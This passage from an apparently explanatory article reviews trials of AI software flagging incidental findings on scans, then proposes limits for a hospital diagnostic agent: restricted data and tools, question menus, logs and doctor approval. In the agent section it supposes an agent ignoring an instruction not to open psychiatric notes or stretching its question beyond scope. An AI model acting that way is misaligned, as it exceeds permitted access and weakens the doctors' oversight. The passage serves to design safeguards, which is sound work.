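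AI INFORM recorded nine deaths in the notification group and two in the other group. The p-value was 0.035, but death was one of 11 secondary outcomes for which the trial reported p-values at 12 months. If notification affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Only four of the nine deaths and one of the two were cardiovascular. The difference is probably due to chance, but the trial offers no evidence that notification saves lives.

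The best evidence on deaths comes from a trial of deliberate heart screening, not of AI searching old scans. AuntMinnie's *Cardiac screening including CT may not reduce mortality* reports that researchers invited 16,736 men to tests that included a calcium scan and left 29,790 others uninvited. After a median of just over five years, the difference in deaths between the groups was not statistically significant. More than a third of the invited men never came, which would have diluted any benefit, but the result is still a reason not to assume that finding more disease will prevent deaths.

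For some conditions, getting a diagnosis hours earlier matters. RSNA's *AI Tools Can Aid in Identifying Incidental Findings* describes software that looks for blood clots in the lungs of cancer patients scanned for other reasons. It caught 91.6% of the clots, and moving the flagged scans to the front of the queue cut the time to diagnosis from days to one hour. The faster diagnosis is a good reason to look for these clots, although it does not show that patients' health improved.

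This evidence may not apply to the kidney stone patient, because the trials used chest scans. Software could look for calcium on an abdominal scan, which usually includes the lower part of the heart. Patel and Williams warn that a routine chest scan can miss calcium, so the hospital shouldn't treat a negative result as an all-clear.

The control groups in these trials also show how withholding a result can become harder to defend. In NOTIFY-1, a radiologist had confirmed calcium in 87 people whom the team did not notify during the comparison. According to Syfrah, PICTURE's investigators planned to notify their control group at the end if notification raised statin rates. That condition could be met without anyone knowing whether notification would improve the patients' health.

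According to *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT*, the 2026 American cholesterol guideline now requires doctors to consider incidental calcium found on ordinary chest scans. Hospitals therefore have much less justification for leaving archived calcium scores unreported.

### Limits on agents

A calcium detector can't decide to examine the liver, but an agent can. Designers therefore have to limit what an agent does along the way as well as what it reports at the end. For an agent that a doctor has asked to explain flank pain, the limits might look like this:

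| Limit | What the hospital allows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | This scan and two years of the patient's records | The agent infers smoking from permitted data |
| Tools | A stone detector, a program that measures the aorta and a blood test search | A permitted program gives a wrong answer |
| Questions | Listed causes of flank pain | The agent interprets "cause" too broadly |
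| Log | A record of every search, program run and result | Nobody reads it |
| Human decision | A named doctor approves each result before it enters the patient's record | The doctor approves too readily |

Limits on data and tools are the easiest to enforce because the hospital can set them outside the model. Even if an agent ignores an instruction not to open psychiatric notes, it can't open them if its account has no access. An agent with no tool for ordering scans can recommend a scan but can't book it.

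Limits on questions are harder to enforce because an agent can present almost any question as part of the search for a cause. The hospital could make the agent choose from a menu of requests, each tied to certain data and programs, but this would prevent some useful searches. For example, if the menu left out the aorta, the agent couldn't follow up a clue that pointed there. The hospital would therefore also need a way for the agent to ask a doctor for more access.

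A log is particularly useful when an agent looks for general patterns. Suppose it tests 200 blood results for a link with kidney stones and reports one with a p-value of 0.001. With the log, readers can see that the agent ran 199 other tests and correct for them. The simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by 200, which gives 0.2, or weak evidence. Readers of the NHANES papers had no such log. But a log that stores every result also stores unsought findings about patients, so the hospital needs a rule for handling urgent findings before it switches the agent on.

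There is little direct evidence that these limits work for medical agents, and most of the supporting evidence comes from simpler systems. Foresight's secure environment controlled access to the records but didn't prevent the dispute over their use.

The evidence for leaving the decision to a person is mixed. In NOTIFY-1, the radiologist who checked the flags rejected about one in nine. Hall reports that newer calcium software agreed with radiologists more than 90% of the time across 5,468 scans, though Blankstein still thinks someone has to verify what it marks. But the British mammography readers missed more cancers when the software had missed them too. A person who approves an agent's results is probably better at rejecting a visible mistake than at noticing what the agent left out.

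Approval also takes time some doctors don't want to give. In a survey described by RSNA, most of the radiologists who responded wanted to sign off on the results of opportunistic screening and put them in a separate section of the report. Yet 28% were willing to spend one to three minutes on the review, and 18% would spend none. A hospital could measure the effect of its own limits by running an agent on old cases with and without them, then counting the unsought findings, the missed emergencies and the minutes doctors spent checking. It would have to decide beforehand what to do if the agent found something serious in a patient discharged years ago.
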